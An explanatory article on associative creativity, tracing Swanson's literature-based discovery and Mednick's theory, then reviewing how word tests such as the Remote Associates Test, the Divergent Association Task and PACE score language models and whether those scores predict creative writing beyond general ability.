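# Measuring associative creativity in large language models, and what it says about scientific ideas

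## What associative creativity is

Associative creativity is the ability to find meaningful connections between distant concepts. Psychologists have studied it since the early 1960s, mostly with word tests. Researchers now look for it in language models too, partly because much scientific discovery seems to consist of making such connections. One of the best-documented examples comes from medicine.

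### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, published a medical hypothesis that he had assembled from other people's papers. It concerned Raynaud's disease, in which cold or emotion makes the small blood vessels in the fingers spasm and the skin turn white. A few researchers had reported that people with the disease have unusually viscous blood and stiff red blood cells. Others, writing about diet, had found that fish oil makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. Swanson drew on 25 articles about fish oil and the blood and 34 about the blood and Raynaud's. He put their findings together to argue that fish oil might help people with the disease, which nobody had suggested in print.

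Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) describe the general pattern in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*. If one literature establishes that A affects B and another that B affects C, a reader of both could infer that A may affect C. The paper calls the two literatures "noninteractive" when neither cites the other and other authors seldom or never cite them together. This suggests, but can't prove, that nobody has considered them together. Fish oil and Raynaud's form a remote association in this sense because they are rarely mentioned together, but an intermediate fact gives a reason to connect them.

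Swanson and Smalheiser think science must be full of such gaps because of specialization. As a field grows, it splits into subfields, each with a literature small enough for its members to follow, so the number of literatures rises while the size of each stays roughly the same. The number of possible pairs of literatures rises much faster, from 4,950 for a hundred literatures to 19,900 for two hundred, and no community of readers can check them all.

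A first trial soon tested the hypothesis. In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), Ralph Digiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College randomly assigned 32 patients to take 12 capsules a day of either fish oil or olive oil. They then cooled the patients' hands and timed the onset of an attack. In the fish oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes to 46.5 after six weeks. Only patients with primary Raynaud's, the kind with no underlying illness, benefited. Among the primary patients who had an attack when cooled at the start, five of 11 on fish oil no longer had one at a later visit, compared with one of nine on olive oil.

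Swanson (1989), in a letter titled *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, cited an early report of this trial as support for his method. The trial does give some support, but its comparison among patients with primary Raynaud's rests on a handful of people, and the later evidence is limited. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine in the treatment of Raynaud's* (2009) covers 20 randomized trials, three of which tested essential fatty acids, the family that includes the active ingredients of fish oil. It reports no significant benefit from any of the nutritional supplements and rates most of the trials as poor quality. Belch, Carlizza and colleagues (2017), in *ESVM guidelines*, a European consensus document, advise patients to keep warm and stop smoking, and recommend calcium channel blockers (drugs that relax blood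 vessels) as the first drug treatment if that fails. So the fish oil link was new, plausible and testable, and one small trial supported it, but fish oil has not become an established treatment.

Later research has perhaps given more support to Swanson's second case. In 1988 he found eleven indirect connections between magnesium deficiency and migraine. One involved "spreading depression", a wave of suppressed activity in the cortex. Magnesium can inhibit this wave, which may play a part in migraine attacks. By Swanson and Smalheiser's count, more than 12 research groups later reported either low magnesium in migraine patients or patients who improved on magnesium supplements.

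Accounts differ on how Swanson arrived at fish oil. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later discovery tool, describes him starting from Raynaud's, finding reports about the blood, and then looking for whatever changes blood in the right direction. According to *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, he did not search in this open-ended way in this case. The blogger someareuseful, in *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?*, sides with critics who see the method as a way to gather evidence for an existing hunch, and adds that Swanson himself had Raynaud's and frequent migraines.

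This matters because chains from A to C are easy to find. The work on mutual information, a measure of how much more often two terms occur together than chance would predict, includes a computer ranking of everything that shares intermediate concepts with Raynaud's. Fish oil came 1,025th by the number of shared intermediates and 1,512th by mutual information. For migraine, magnesium came 166th and 458th on the same measures. A program that listed every possible link would have included fish oil, but a reader starting at the top would probably have given up long before reaching it. Swanson and Smalheiser's software, ARROWSMITH, listed the words that the titles in two literatures had in common, and they left it to an expert to recognize which of those words pointed to a real argument. They wrote that a chain doesn't prove anything about A and C and only picks out a question worth investigating.

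### Mednick's theory

A quarter of a century earlier, the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick had made remoteness central to a theory of all creative thought, in art as much as in science. *The associative basis of the creative process* (Mednick, 1962) describes creative thinking as forming associated elements into new combinations that meet some requirement or are useful in some way. Mednick added that "the more mutually remote the elements of the new combination, the more creative" the result. He named three ways to reach such a combination. In serendipity, an accident puts two elements side by side. In similarity, one element brings a similar one to mind. In mediation, a third element connects the two, as blood viscosity connects fish oil and Raynaud's.

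Mednick proposed that some people manage this more often than others because their associative hierarchies differ. An associative hierarchy ranks a person's associates for a word by strength, meaning how likely each is to come to mind. In a steep hierarchy for "table", "chair" is very strong and everything after it is weak, so the person answers "chair" and comes up with little else. In a flat hierarchy, "chair" is only somewhat stronger than "leg" or "food", so less obvious answers are more likely to come up. Beaty, Silvia and Nusbaum (2014) describe how people with steep hierarchies soon run out of associations, while people with flat ones keep producing remote associations at a steady rate. Mednick also expected people with flat hierarchies to start more slowly, because they have no dominant answer.

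For fifty years nobody directly tested the main claim of Mednick's model, until Benedek and Neubauer (2013) did so in *Revisiting Mednick’s Model on Creativity-Related Differences in Associative Hierarchies*. They gave 150 students six common words, such as "street" and "king", and had them write down every association they could in 60 seconds per word. They also scored each student's creativity from a test of unusual uses for objects and from two self-report measures, and compared the top third with the bottom third. For each word they took the ten most common associates and measured how often each group produced them. On average, about 70 percent of students gave the strongest associate and about 22 percent gave the tenth, and this decline was the same in both groups. It was also the same when they defined creativity by the uses test alone or by self-report alone.

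The more creative students did produce associations faster, about 16 a minute against 13, and they were faster from the beginning, contrary to Mednick's prediction of a slow start. Their answers were also less common, but most of that difference vanished once Benedek and Neubauer allowed for speed. Everybody begins with the obvious answers and moves on to rarer ones, and a faster person gets to the rare ones sooner. Benedek and Neubauer conclude that creative people have much the same associations as anyone else but better access to them. A flat hierarchy is therefore probably not why creative people give less common answers. Mednick could still be partly right, since the study's method can't measure the strength of very rare associates, and all of its subjects were students, not people who had produced major creative work.

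Moderately rare associations may be a better sign of creativity than common or nearly unique ones. Benedek and Neubauer's review describes a 1976 study by Harrison Gough of scientists and university students whose peers and supervisors had rated their creativity. The higher-rated people gave more answers that between 1 and 10 percent of people give. Neither common nor nearly unique answers were linked to higher ratings. This is only one study, but it fits the mathematician Henri Poincaré's view that the most fertile combinations often join distant fields, though most combinations of distant things are sterile.

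### Kinds of creativity

Psychologists usually define a creative product as one that is both new and useful, or at least fit for its purpose. Mednick's definition already contains both conditions. The words "table" and "chair" fit together, but the pair is not new. Pairing "table" with a randomly chosen word such as "glacier" is new but has no evident point.

Novelty and usefulness are both hard to judge. An idea can be new to one person and familiar to another. Swanson and Smalheiser judge novelty only by the public record, because nobody can find out whether the idea had once occurred to some physician. Usefulness can take years to establish, and for fish oil it remains unsettled.

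The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity. Combinatorial creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. Exploratory creativity finds something unnoticed within an accepted style or theory, as when a chess player discovers a strong new opening. Transformational creativity changes the rules of the style or theory, allowing ideas that the old rules excluded, as when geometers gave up Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Associative creativity is mainly combinatorial, as are the related processes of analogy and conceptual blending.

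Some psychologists go further and treat all creativity as a matter of combining existing ideas. The philosopher Paul Thagard analyzed 100 breakthrough discoveries and 100 historic inventions and found that all of them could be broken down this way. But almost any idea can be broken into parts once somebody has had it, so we can't tell from his analysis whether finding the right parts was the hard step. Still, his analysis is a reason to take association seriously as an ingredient of even very large discoveries.

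Psychologists also distinguish two kinds of thinking. Divergent thinking means producing many different answers to an open question. In Benedek and Neubauer's uses test, for example, students had two minutes to think of uses for a wine bottle, and raters scored each idea from 0 to 3 for originality. Convergent thinking means finding the one answer that fits several unrelated clues. In an item in the style of Mednick's Remote Associates Test, the clues are "rat", "blue" and "cottage", and the answer is "cheese". Associative creativity needs both kinds of thinking. Someone who starts from Raynaud's has to think of many things that could be relevant to it, then settle on a substance that changes the blood in the required direction.

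### Terms for the study of language models

A language model is a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible continuation, and sampling means drawing one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how even the probabilities are, with higher temperatures making them more even. Suppose that, after a sentence about a table, a model gives "chair" 70 percent, "leg" 20 and "food" 10. At temperature 1 the probabilities stay the same, at temperature 2 they become about 52, 28 and 20, and at temperature 0.5 about 91, 7 and 2. This looks a lot like flattening or steepening one of Mednick's hierarchies, but a high temperature also raises the chance of words that make no sense.

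A language model is first trained only to predict text, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. All later training is called post-training. Developers use it to turn the base model into an assistant, for instance by training on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of the model's answers.

An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word or a text. A program learns embeddings so that similar meanings get similar vectors. Two embeddings are compared by the cosine of the angle between them, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. Semantic distance is one minus that cosine, so a larger distance means the words or texts are less related.

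Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let "table" be (3, 4), "chair" (4, 3) and "glacier" (4, −3), all of length 5. For "table" and "chair", the products add up to 24, so the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96 and the distance is 0.04. For "table" and "glacier", the products cancel, so the cosine is 0 and the distance is 1. The measure captures only remoteness, so any unrelated pair gets a high score, whether or not there is a reason to connect the two words.

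To score meaning and quality, researchers often use an LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) that grades other models' output according to written instructions. A judge can grade thousands of answers cheaply, so researchers need to check its grades against people's grades.

Researchers usually express the agreement between two measures as a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. At 1 the scores move in perfect step, and at 0 they have no linear relation. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two sets have in common. Among Benedek and Neubauer's students, the correlation between the uses test and a questionnaire about having ideas in everyday life was 0.31, so two accepted measures of creativity shared only about a tenth of their variation.

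## Word tests borrowed from psychology

Researchers measuring associative creativity in language models have mostly begun with short word tests that psychologists made for people. These tests need only text, take a minute or two, and allow automatic scoring, so researchers can give the same items to thousands of people and dozens of models. The best known are the Remote Associates Test and the Divergent Association Task. Two newer tests build on the same ideas. One is a version of the Divergent Association Task with a cue word, and the other, PACE, uses chains of free association.

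### The Remote Associates Test

Each item of Mednick's Remote Associates Test has three clue words and one answer. The answer to "cottage", "swiss" and "cake" is "cheese", as in cottage cheese, Swiss cheese and cheesecake. The score is the number of right answers. Many researchers now draw their items from a set of 144 that Edward Bowden and Mark Jung-Beeman published in 2003, in which the answer forms a compound word or common phrase with each clue. The study *Optimally sequencing semantic search predicts creativity* (2026) gave people 15 seconds for each of eight such items, including "tank", "hill" and "secret", whose answer is "top".

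The test follows directly from Mednick's theory, but it is an odd way to measure creativity because it has an answer key. The solver finds nothing new, since the item's writer had already made the connection and the phrases were already ordinary English. An answer the writer did not foresee counts as wrong, however good it is. Swanson had no answer key for fish oil, so he needed more than the convergent thinking the test measures.

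Language models pose a further problem because training them to predict the next word gives them a lot of practice at knowing what follows "cottage". In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) gave 30 items to more than 50 models, which had to reply with a single word. A dozen models got at least 28 right. One of the best, with 29, was a Mistral model from July 2024, while the smallest Llama model from Meta got none. The test can still separate weak models from strong ones, but it can barely distinguish among the strongest, and the scores mostly follow general ability.

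### The Divergent Association Task

Before 2021, the usual measure of divergent thinking was the Alternative Uses Test, in which people list unusual uses for objects. Benedek and Neubauer gave their students a similar test. Raters count the uses (fluency), count the categories they fall into (flexibility) and judge how rare they are (originality). Scoring is slow, and the result depends on who else took the test. For example, using a paper clip to change the card in a smartphone was once a rare answer but later became one of the most common.

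Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021), in *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*, proposed something simpler, the Divergent Association Task, or DAT. A person writes down "10 words that are as different from each other as possible". Only single nouns count, and the instructions rule out names, technical terms and looking around the room for ideas. A program keeps the first seven valid words, so a few spelling mistakes do no harm, and looks up their embeddings in GloVe, a collection of word vectors computed from billions of web pages. Seven words make 21 pairs. The score is the average semantic distance over those pairs, times 100. For n words,

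DAT = 100 × (sum of the distances between all pairs) ÷ (n(n − 1)/2).

Take "bag", "shoes" and "tree", three words from an answer that Olson and colleagues print. The distance from "bag" to "shoes" is 0.50, from "bag" to "tree" 0.73, and from "shoes" to "tree" 0.80. The average is 0.677, which is multiplied by 100 to give a score of 67.7. "Bag" and "shoes" lower the score because people mention them in similar contexts. Replacing "shoes" with "office" changes the distances to 0.81, 0.73 and 0.78 and raises the score to 77.3. Replacing "shoes" with "bee" raises it only to 69.7, because "bee" is close to "tree". Three words from a better answer, "hippo", "prickle" and "violin", score 90.

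Most people score between 65 and 90, with an average a little under 80. A score under 50 often means that somebody misread the instructions and wrote opposites. "Day" and "night" differ in meaning, but they appear in the same sentences, so their vectors are close. The highest possible score for seven words is about 117, although Olson and colleagues give 200 as the theoretical maximum. A score of 200 would require every pair of vectors to point in opposite directions, which is impossible with more than two vectors. If each of the seven vectors has length 1, the squared length of their sum is seven plus the sum of the cosines of all 42 ordered pairs. A squared length can't be negative, so the cosines must average at least −1/6, which limits the score to about 117. A score in the 90s is therefore closer to the maximum than the 200 figure implies.

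Olson and colleagues tested how well the score reflects creativity in people by comparing it several times with the Alternative Uses Test. In the first sample, the score's correlations with flexibility and originality were 0.51 and 0.50 among the 57 people who had followed the instructions most closely, but 0.34 and 0.32 among all participants. A second sample of 225 people, with no such selection, gave 0.35 and 0.32. The lower figures are the better guide because they come from unselected participants. In a third, larger study, which used a shortened uses test, the correlation was only 0.13.

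In another test, people see two clue words, such as "giraffe" and "scarf", and look for a word that relates to both, such as "neck". Raters then judge how well it fits. The DAT correlated with these ratings at 0.22 to 0.34. These correlations are modest, but the older tests correlate with each other no more strongly. The DAT is also fairly stable. Fifty people took it twice, two weeks apart, and their scores correlated at 0.73.

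Scores on the Alternative Uses Test are only weakly related to what people actually create. Schapiro and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, which pool many earlier studies, that found correlations of 0.17 and 0.22 between test scores and self-reported creative achievement. They also cite a review that found a correlation close to zero. Even at 0.22, test scores account for only about 5 percent of the variation in reported achievement.

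The DAT predicts scores on the uses test, and the uses test predicts achievement, but this doesn't show that the DAT predicts achievement. Suppose the DAT correlates with the uses test at 0.5, and the uses test with achievement at 0.2. If the DAT were related to achievement only through the uses test, the two would correlate at 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, but any value from −0.75 to 0.95 is mathematically possible. Only a direct comparison of DAT scores with creative work can show how closely they are related. The DAT's website, under *Frequently asked questions*, describes the test as measuring "only a sliver" of creativity.

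### A cue word and chains of association

The DAT scores only the distance between words, so it covers only half of the usual definition of creativity. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) tried to add the other half with the Conditional DAT, which has nearly the same instructions but also requires the ten words to be associated with a cue word. They took 539 cues from common English nouns. For the cue "unity", Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answered with "fragmentation", "diversity", "harmony", "whole", "difference", "separation", "aggregate", "coalition", "relationship" and "inclusion".

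This answer gets two scores. Novelty is the ordinary DAT score of the words. Appropriateness is their average closeness to the cue:

appropriateness = 100 × (1 + average cosine between the cue and each word).

A list of words unrelated to the cue scores about 100 for appropriateness. To qualify, a model must beat lists of random nouns on this measure by a statistically significant margin over all its cues. Its final score is then its average novelty. Nakajima and colleagues found that every model they tested qualified. Smaller, cheaper models mostly got the highest final scores, while larger ones gave words closer to the cue. In a comparison with 11 people, the smaller models were nearer to human novelty, and many of the larger ones gave words closer to the cue than people did.

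These results don't show that small models are more creative. The relevance threshold is low and applies to a model's average. Once a model passes it, the final score gives no credit for further relevance, even though greater relevance reduces the novelty a model can reach. If each word in a list has a cosine of 0.44 with the cue and the words are otherwise unrelated, any two of them have a cosine of 0.44², or about 0.19, with each other, and novelty can be no more than about 81. At a cosine of 0.33, the limit is about 89.

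Schapiro and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 72.7 for novelty and GPT-5.4 scored 68.6. The older model's answers were less closely connected to the cue, which by itself could account for a lead of eight points, more than the actual lead of four. This rough calculation suggests that the ranking rewards weaker connections to the cue. Nakajima and colleagues recommend showing the scores for novelty and connection to the cue side by side, which is a more informative way to read the test.

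In PACE (Parallel Association Chain Evaluation), which Qiu and Hu (2025) describe in *Deep Associations, High Creativity*, a model names three words associated with a seed word. Each of the three starts its own chain, which continues to 20 words including the seed. Each new word must be associated only with the word just before it, and the model must briefly explain each link. One chain that Schapiro and colleagues print moves in ordinary steps from "rock" to "stone", "pebble", "beach", "sand", "hourglass" and "time", and eventually reaches "dog", "collar" and "shirt", which have little to do with rocks.

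The score measures how far each new word is from everything before it. For a chain of L words,

PACE = average, over positions 2 to L, of the mean distance between the word at that position and all the earlier words.

The distances between "bag", "shoes" and "tree" illustrate the scoring, although people are unlikely to produce this chain by free association. In that order, "shoes" is 0.50 from "bag", and "tree" is on average 0.765 from the two words before it, so the score is 0.63. In the order "tree", "shoes", "bag", the same words score 0.71 because the large distance between "tree" and "shoes" comes first. Qiu and Hu average three chains for each of 110 seed words, for a total of 6,270 new words per model.

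The method comes from forward flow, a psychological measure that correlates with the Alternative Uses Test at 0.43 to 0.49. Earlier researchers had collected such chains from people, so Qiu and Hu could compare people and models directly. The 20 or so leading models of May 2025 did about as well as a representative group of American adults, and professional actors did clearly better than both. Human chains scored from 0.35 to 0.85, and model chains from 0.69 to 0.83. The models' words were also more concrete, and people made more kinds of links, including links by sound.

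### How people and models compare

Early comparisons on the DAT favored the models. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 89.1, higher than 96 percent of 8,572 people, and that GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.8, a little above the human average. They set the models to always choose the most probable next word, so each score comes from a single answer.

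The largest comparison, *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, January 2026), used 100,000 English speakers drawn from visitors to the DAT website, split equally between men and women and across five age groups. The researchers collected 500 answers from each model and scored all the answers the same way. GPT-4 scored above the average person, and Google's GeminiPro matched the average. GPT-4-turbo, a later model, scored below GPT-4. Raising the temperature improved GPT-4's score to 85.6, higher than 72 percent of the people.

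Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues added models released up to June 2025. Several beat the average person, but none reached the mean of the top 50 percent of people, which is the study's best-known result. Two features of the study limit what we can conclude from this. The participants had come to the website after hearing about the test, so they were probably keener on word puzzles than most people. The top half were also the people who scored highest on one attempt at the DAT, so their mean was bound to be above average, and nobody had measured their creativity in any other way.

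Models have improved since then. Schapiro and colleagues tested 55 models, and 53 scored above 78.4, the average that Olson and colleagues found for people on the same GloVe scale. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 led with 91.7, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 91.2, and both companies have since released newer models. The table shows how some of the 55 models scored on all four tests.

| Model | Remote Associates (% right) | DAT | Conditional DAT (novelty) | PACE |
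|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80.0 | 78.9 | 72.7 | 0.715 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.0 | 88.5 | 69.8 | 0.701 |
| Mistral Large (July 2024) | 96.7 | 88.2 | 70.4 | 0.737 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.3 | 89.7 | 71.1 | 0.761 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.3 | 91.7 | 68.6 | 0.727 |

Which model looks most creative depends on the test. GPT-5.4 has the highest DAT score but an ordinary PACE score. Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a good home computer, missed half of the Remote Associates items, yet its DAT score is only about three points below GPT-5.4's.

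Nobody has scored the best current models against the 100,000 people, but we can roughly estimate whether they also beat the top half. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) pooled scores from 26,585 people from 159 countries or regions, with an average of 80.9 and a standard deviation, or typical spread around the average, of 6.6. If the scores follow a bell curve, the top half averages about 86 and the top tenth about 92. GPT-5.4 would then be well above the top half's average and about level with the top tenth's.

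That estimate probably overstates the models' performance. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues used the original rules, which forbid technical terms. Schapiro and colleagues left that rule out, so their models could use words such as "quasar" and "antibody". Rare words tend to get large distances in GloVe, which bases its vectors for them on little text. The human average also varies between studies. *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* (2024) reports 76.95, almost four points below the figure of Zhuo and colleagues, so a model that scores 79 is above the human average in one study and below it in the other.

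Zhuo and colleagues tested 35 models with 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), collecting 700 answers from each. Larger models generally scored higher, but a curve that levels off fitted the scores better than a straight line. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models, so Zhuo and colleagues used estimates, but the result held when they left those models out.

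### Why a high score can mean little

A program that picks nouns at random from a dictionary, without regard to meaning, does very well on the DAT. Chen and Ding tried this in 2023 with nouns from WordNet, a large machine-readable dictionary, and the random lists beat most people and most models. Nakajima and colleagues repeated the test with newer models. To reduce the advantage of rare words, they replaced GloVe with Sentence-BERT, which builds a word's vector from smaller pieces and so handles rare words better. No family of models beat the random nouns at any temperature.

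The DAT can still be useful for people. A person can't easily draw words at random, because each word brings up its neighbors, and avoiding them takes some effort. The test presumably picks up that effort. Chen and Ding similarly argue that the DAT works for people because people search for words through a network of associations. A computer program doesn't have to search that way, and if it doesn't, its score doesn't reflect the same ability.

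Schapiro and colleagues wrote a program to get a high score. It starts with a random noun from a list of about 42,000, then repeatedly adds the unused noun whose average cosine with the words chosen so far is lowest. This is a greedy method, meaning it takes the best next step without looking ahead. Over 120 runs, the program averaged 94.1, against 81.1 for 55 models and 78.4 for people. The program and the models were scored the same way, by averaging three kinds of embedding, so the 13-point gap between them is a direct comparison. The human figure is on a slightly different scale, because they had only GloVe scores for people.

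The greedy program scores high without creativity, but models may get their high scores in a different way. Schapiro and colleagues list three possibilities. A model may have memorized a list of distant words, it may have learned something like the greedy procedure in training, or it may have a general ability to make distant associations. Only the last should help it with other creative work. The best scorers return many of the same words every time, which fits memorization best but doesn't rule out the others.

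There is some evidence that models' training text included descriptions of the test. In one experiment, Nakajima and colleagues told models to produce ten words that maximize the score on the "Divergent Association Task (DAT)", without explaining the task or its scoring. Most families of models scored higher than they did with the proper instructions, which they could hardly have done without such training text. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues concede that they can't tell which of their models had encountered the test in training. The DAT website treats only a person's first attempt as valid, because anyone who has seen the distances between their words can raise their score afterwards. A model trained on descriptions of the scoring has a similar advantage.

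The older tests have the same problem in a simpler form, because a model can memorize their answers. Qiu and Hu mention a 2022 study by Claire Stevenson and colleagues in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, repeated answers from psychology journals and test manuals. Every commonly used item of the Remote Associates Test has been in print for years, usually with its solution. PACE is harder to memorize because it has no list of right answers, though a model could still learn which kinds of chains move furthest in meaning.

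Other results count against the idea that models only recite. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also asked each model to list ten words with no further instructions. Every model scored significantly higher with the real DAT instructions, so being asked for distant words does change the models' answers. When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were told to vary the etymology of the words, their scores rose further. A model also can't look up the GloVe distances while it answers, so it has to rely on what it has learned about how words relate. This knowledge of semantic distance falls short of associative creativity because the test doesn't require any connection between the words.

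### Puzzles with an answer key

Some newer tests return to puzzles with set answers but make them harder. In one round of the British television quiz *Only Connect*, a team must sort a wall of 16 clues into four groups of four. The writers include red herrings, clues that seem to belong to more than one group, so the obvious association is often wrong. Saeid Alavi Naeini and colleagues turned these walls into a test for language models in their 2023 paper, *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings*. CresOWLve, from Mete Ismayilzada and colleagues in 2026, also has creative puzzles, which require real-world knowledge to solve. Schapiro and colleagues class both as tests of convergent thinking, along with the Remote Associates Test.

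Random nouns and the greedy program both fail on a wall, because a group counts only if its four clues belong together. Red herrings also penalize a solver who settles for the strongest association, which is what Mednick would expect of someone with a steep hierarchy. But the puzzle's writers made all the connections in advance. A model that solves every wall has shown that it can recover links that somebody else hid, and a useful link that nobody had thought of would be marked wrong.

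## Whether word tests predict creative work by models

A word test is useful for judging a model's creativity only if models that do well on it also do better creative work. In people, psychologists have found at most a modest link between the two. In *Human-AI Co-Creativity*, an overview of a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, Singla, Ravichander and colleagues (2026) treat the question as open for models and warn that a high or low score on the Remote Associates Test doesn't necessarily reflect what a model can create.

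Qiu and Hu compared PACE's ranking of 30 models with the creative writing ranking on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The two rankings correlated at 0.739. PACE correlated less with Arena's overall ranking (0.660) and with MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam of academic knowledge and reasoning (0.505). Qiu and Hu took this as a sign that PACE captures creativity better than it captures general performance. But a model that is better at most things will probably both write better and produce more distant word associations, so general ability could account for much of the 0.739 correlation.

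Schapiro and colleagues tried to separate the two. In the latest version of their study, from November 2026, they compared 55 models' scores on the four word tests with the models' scores on seven existing benchmarks of creative work. For the three tests that use embeddings, they averaged results over three kinds of embedding. The table shows how closely scores on each benchmark follow scores on MMLU-Pro, their measure of general ability. The figure for LiveIdeaBench comes from the study's first version.

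| Benchmark | What the model does | What produces the score | Correlation with MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena creative writing | Answers users' writing requests | People's votes | 0.87 |
| EQ-Bench creative writing | Responds to 32 difficult prompts, on humor and romance among others | An LLM judge comparing pairs of answers | 0.77 |
| Mazur creative writing | Writes a short story containing required elements | Several LLM judges | 0.47 |
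| Hivemind | Answers the same open question repeatedly | Semantic distance between the answers | −0.59 |
| NoveltyBench | Answers the same open question repeatedly | A formula that rewards quality and discounts repeats | −0.32 |
| Kombine | Links and blends unrelated things from Wikidata, a public database of facts | Embeddings and LLM judges | 0.61 |
| LiveIdeaBench | Proposes a research idea from one keyword | Several LLM judges | 0.18 |

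### Removing general ability

Arena's writing ranking correlates with MMLU-Pro at 0.87, so the two share about three quarters of their variation. Any test that tracks general ability will therefore correlate with the writing ranking, even if it doesn't measure creativity. For example, a test that correlates with MMLU-Pro at 0.7 and has no other connection to writing would correlate with the writing ranking at 0.7 × 0.87 = 0.61. The Remote Associates Test correlates with the writing ranking at 0.62.

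Psychologists have a milder version of this problem. Among people, divergent thinking scores correlate with intelligence at up to 0.37, and researchers usually remove the effect of intelligence before they say that a test measures creativity. Schapiro and colleagues do the same for models and give each test two scores. Validity is the plain correlation between the test score X and the benchmark score Y, written r(X, Y). Capability-independent validity, which they call "specificity", is the correlation that remains once they have removed general ability, g, from the benchmark:

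r(X, Y | g) = r(X, Y − Ŷ).

Here Ŷ is the benchmark score that a straight-line fit predicts from g. The calculation subtracts each model's predicted benchmark score from its actual score, then correlates the differences with the creativity test scores. For example, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored 87 percent on MMLU-Pro, but their Arena writing ratings were 1,376 and 1,462. MMLU-Pro scores can't explain that difference, so a creativity test is useful if its scores can. This is a semi-partial correlation because it removes general ability only from the benchmark scores.

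With a single measure of general ability, the same quantity can be written as

r(X, Y | g) = (v − aR) ÷ √(1 − R²),

where v is the test's validity, a is its correlation with general ability, and R is the benchmark's correlation with general ability. The product aR is the correlation that general ability would produce by itself, like the 0.61 in the example. The division rescales what is left.

The correction matters for the claim that a word test measures creativity. Someone who only wants to choose a good model for writing fiction can use the uncorrected correlation, whatever its cause. But the MMLU-Pro score would be a better guide than the Remote Associates Test, because it follows the Arena writing ranking much more closely.

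### The limit on capability-independent validity

Schapiro and colleagues proved a theorem that limits the second score by the first. For a test whose validity is zero or more,

|r(X, Y | g)| ≤ v√(1 − R²) + |R|√(1 − v²).

Their proof uses the fact that the correlations among three quantities limit one another. If the test correlates strongly with the benchmark, and the benchmark correlates strongly with general ability, then the correlation between the test and general ability can't be too low.

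Even a test that predicted the Arena writing ranking perfectly would have a capability-independent validity of only about 0.49, because most of what it predicted would be general ability. A correlation can be treated as the cosine of an angle, like the cosine between two embeddings, so a correlation of 0.87 puts the ranking about 30 degrees from general ability. The remainder of the ranking after removing general ability is at a right angle to general ability, and so about 60 degrees from the ranking. A perfectly valid test points in the same direction as the ranking, so its correlation with the remainder is √(1 − 0.87²), or about 0.49.

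The less valid a test is, the wider the range of correlations it can have with the remainder. A test with a validity of 0.62 is about 52 degrees from the ranking and can lie in any direction at that angle, so it can come within about 9 degrees of the remainder. The formula gives the corresponding correlation, 0.62 × 0.493 + 0.87 × 0.785 = 0.99.

The Remote Associates Test has a capability-independent validity of only 0.08 to 0.28 on the three writing benchmarks because it mostly measures general ability. The ceiling doesn't explain these low values. On Arena writing, a test with the same raw validity (0.62) could have kept nearly all of its predictive power if it had correlated with general ability at only about 0.15. To end up between 0.08 and 0.28, the Remote Associates Test has to correlate with general ability at roughly 0.55 to 0.67.

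### Creative writing and output diversity

After controlling for MMLU-Pro scores, none of the Remote Associates Test's correlations with writing is statistically significant, and Schapiro and colleagues conclude that the test is effectively a proxy for general capability. The DAT's correlations with all three writing benchmarks remain significant, and it is the best predictor of creative writing among the four tests. The strength of this result depends on how general ability is measured. In the first version of the study, from May 2026, Schapiro and colleagues controlled for the overall Arena rating as well as MMLU-Pro. The DAT's correlation with Arena writing then fell from 0.51 to 0.05. Its correlations with EQ-Bench and the Mazur benchmark fell from 0.71 to 0.41 and from 0.66 to 0.49, but both were still significant.

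Controlling for MMLU-Pro alone may leave some general ability in the DAT's correlation with the writing rating, because a multiple-choice exam misses abilities that Arena's voters probably reward, such as following instructions and explaining things clearly. But controlling for Arena's overall rating may also remove much of the writing skill, since voters presumably like good writing in every kind of answer, and the overall and writing ratings correlate at 0.98. After that control, even a perfectly valid test could keep a correlation of only 0.20. The DAT's 0.05 is therefore weak evidence against it, but its independent link to the one writing benchmark that people judge is uncertain.

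The other two results are also less firm than they look. The first version also gives separate figures for each kind of embedding. For EQ-Bench, the DAT's remaining correlation was significant only with Sentence-BERT, and for the Mazur benchmark only with FastText, a collection of word vectors similar to GloVe. The same answers were scored with each embedding, so a solid effect shouldn't depend so much on which one is used, although with this few models some of the variation is chance.

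Under the stricter control, PACE's correlations with the writing benchmarks fell from 0.73–0.79 to 0.11–0.21, which counts against Qiu and Hu's interpretation of their own figures.

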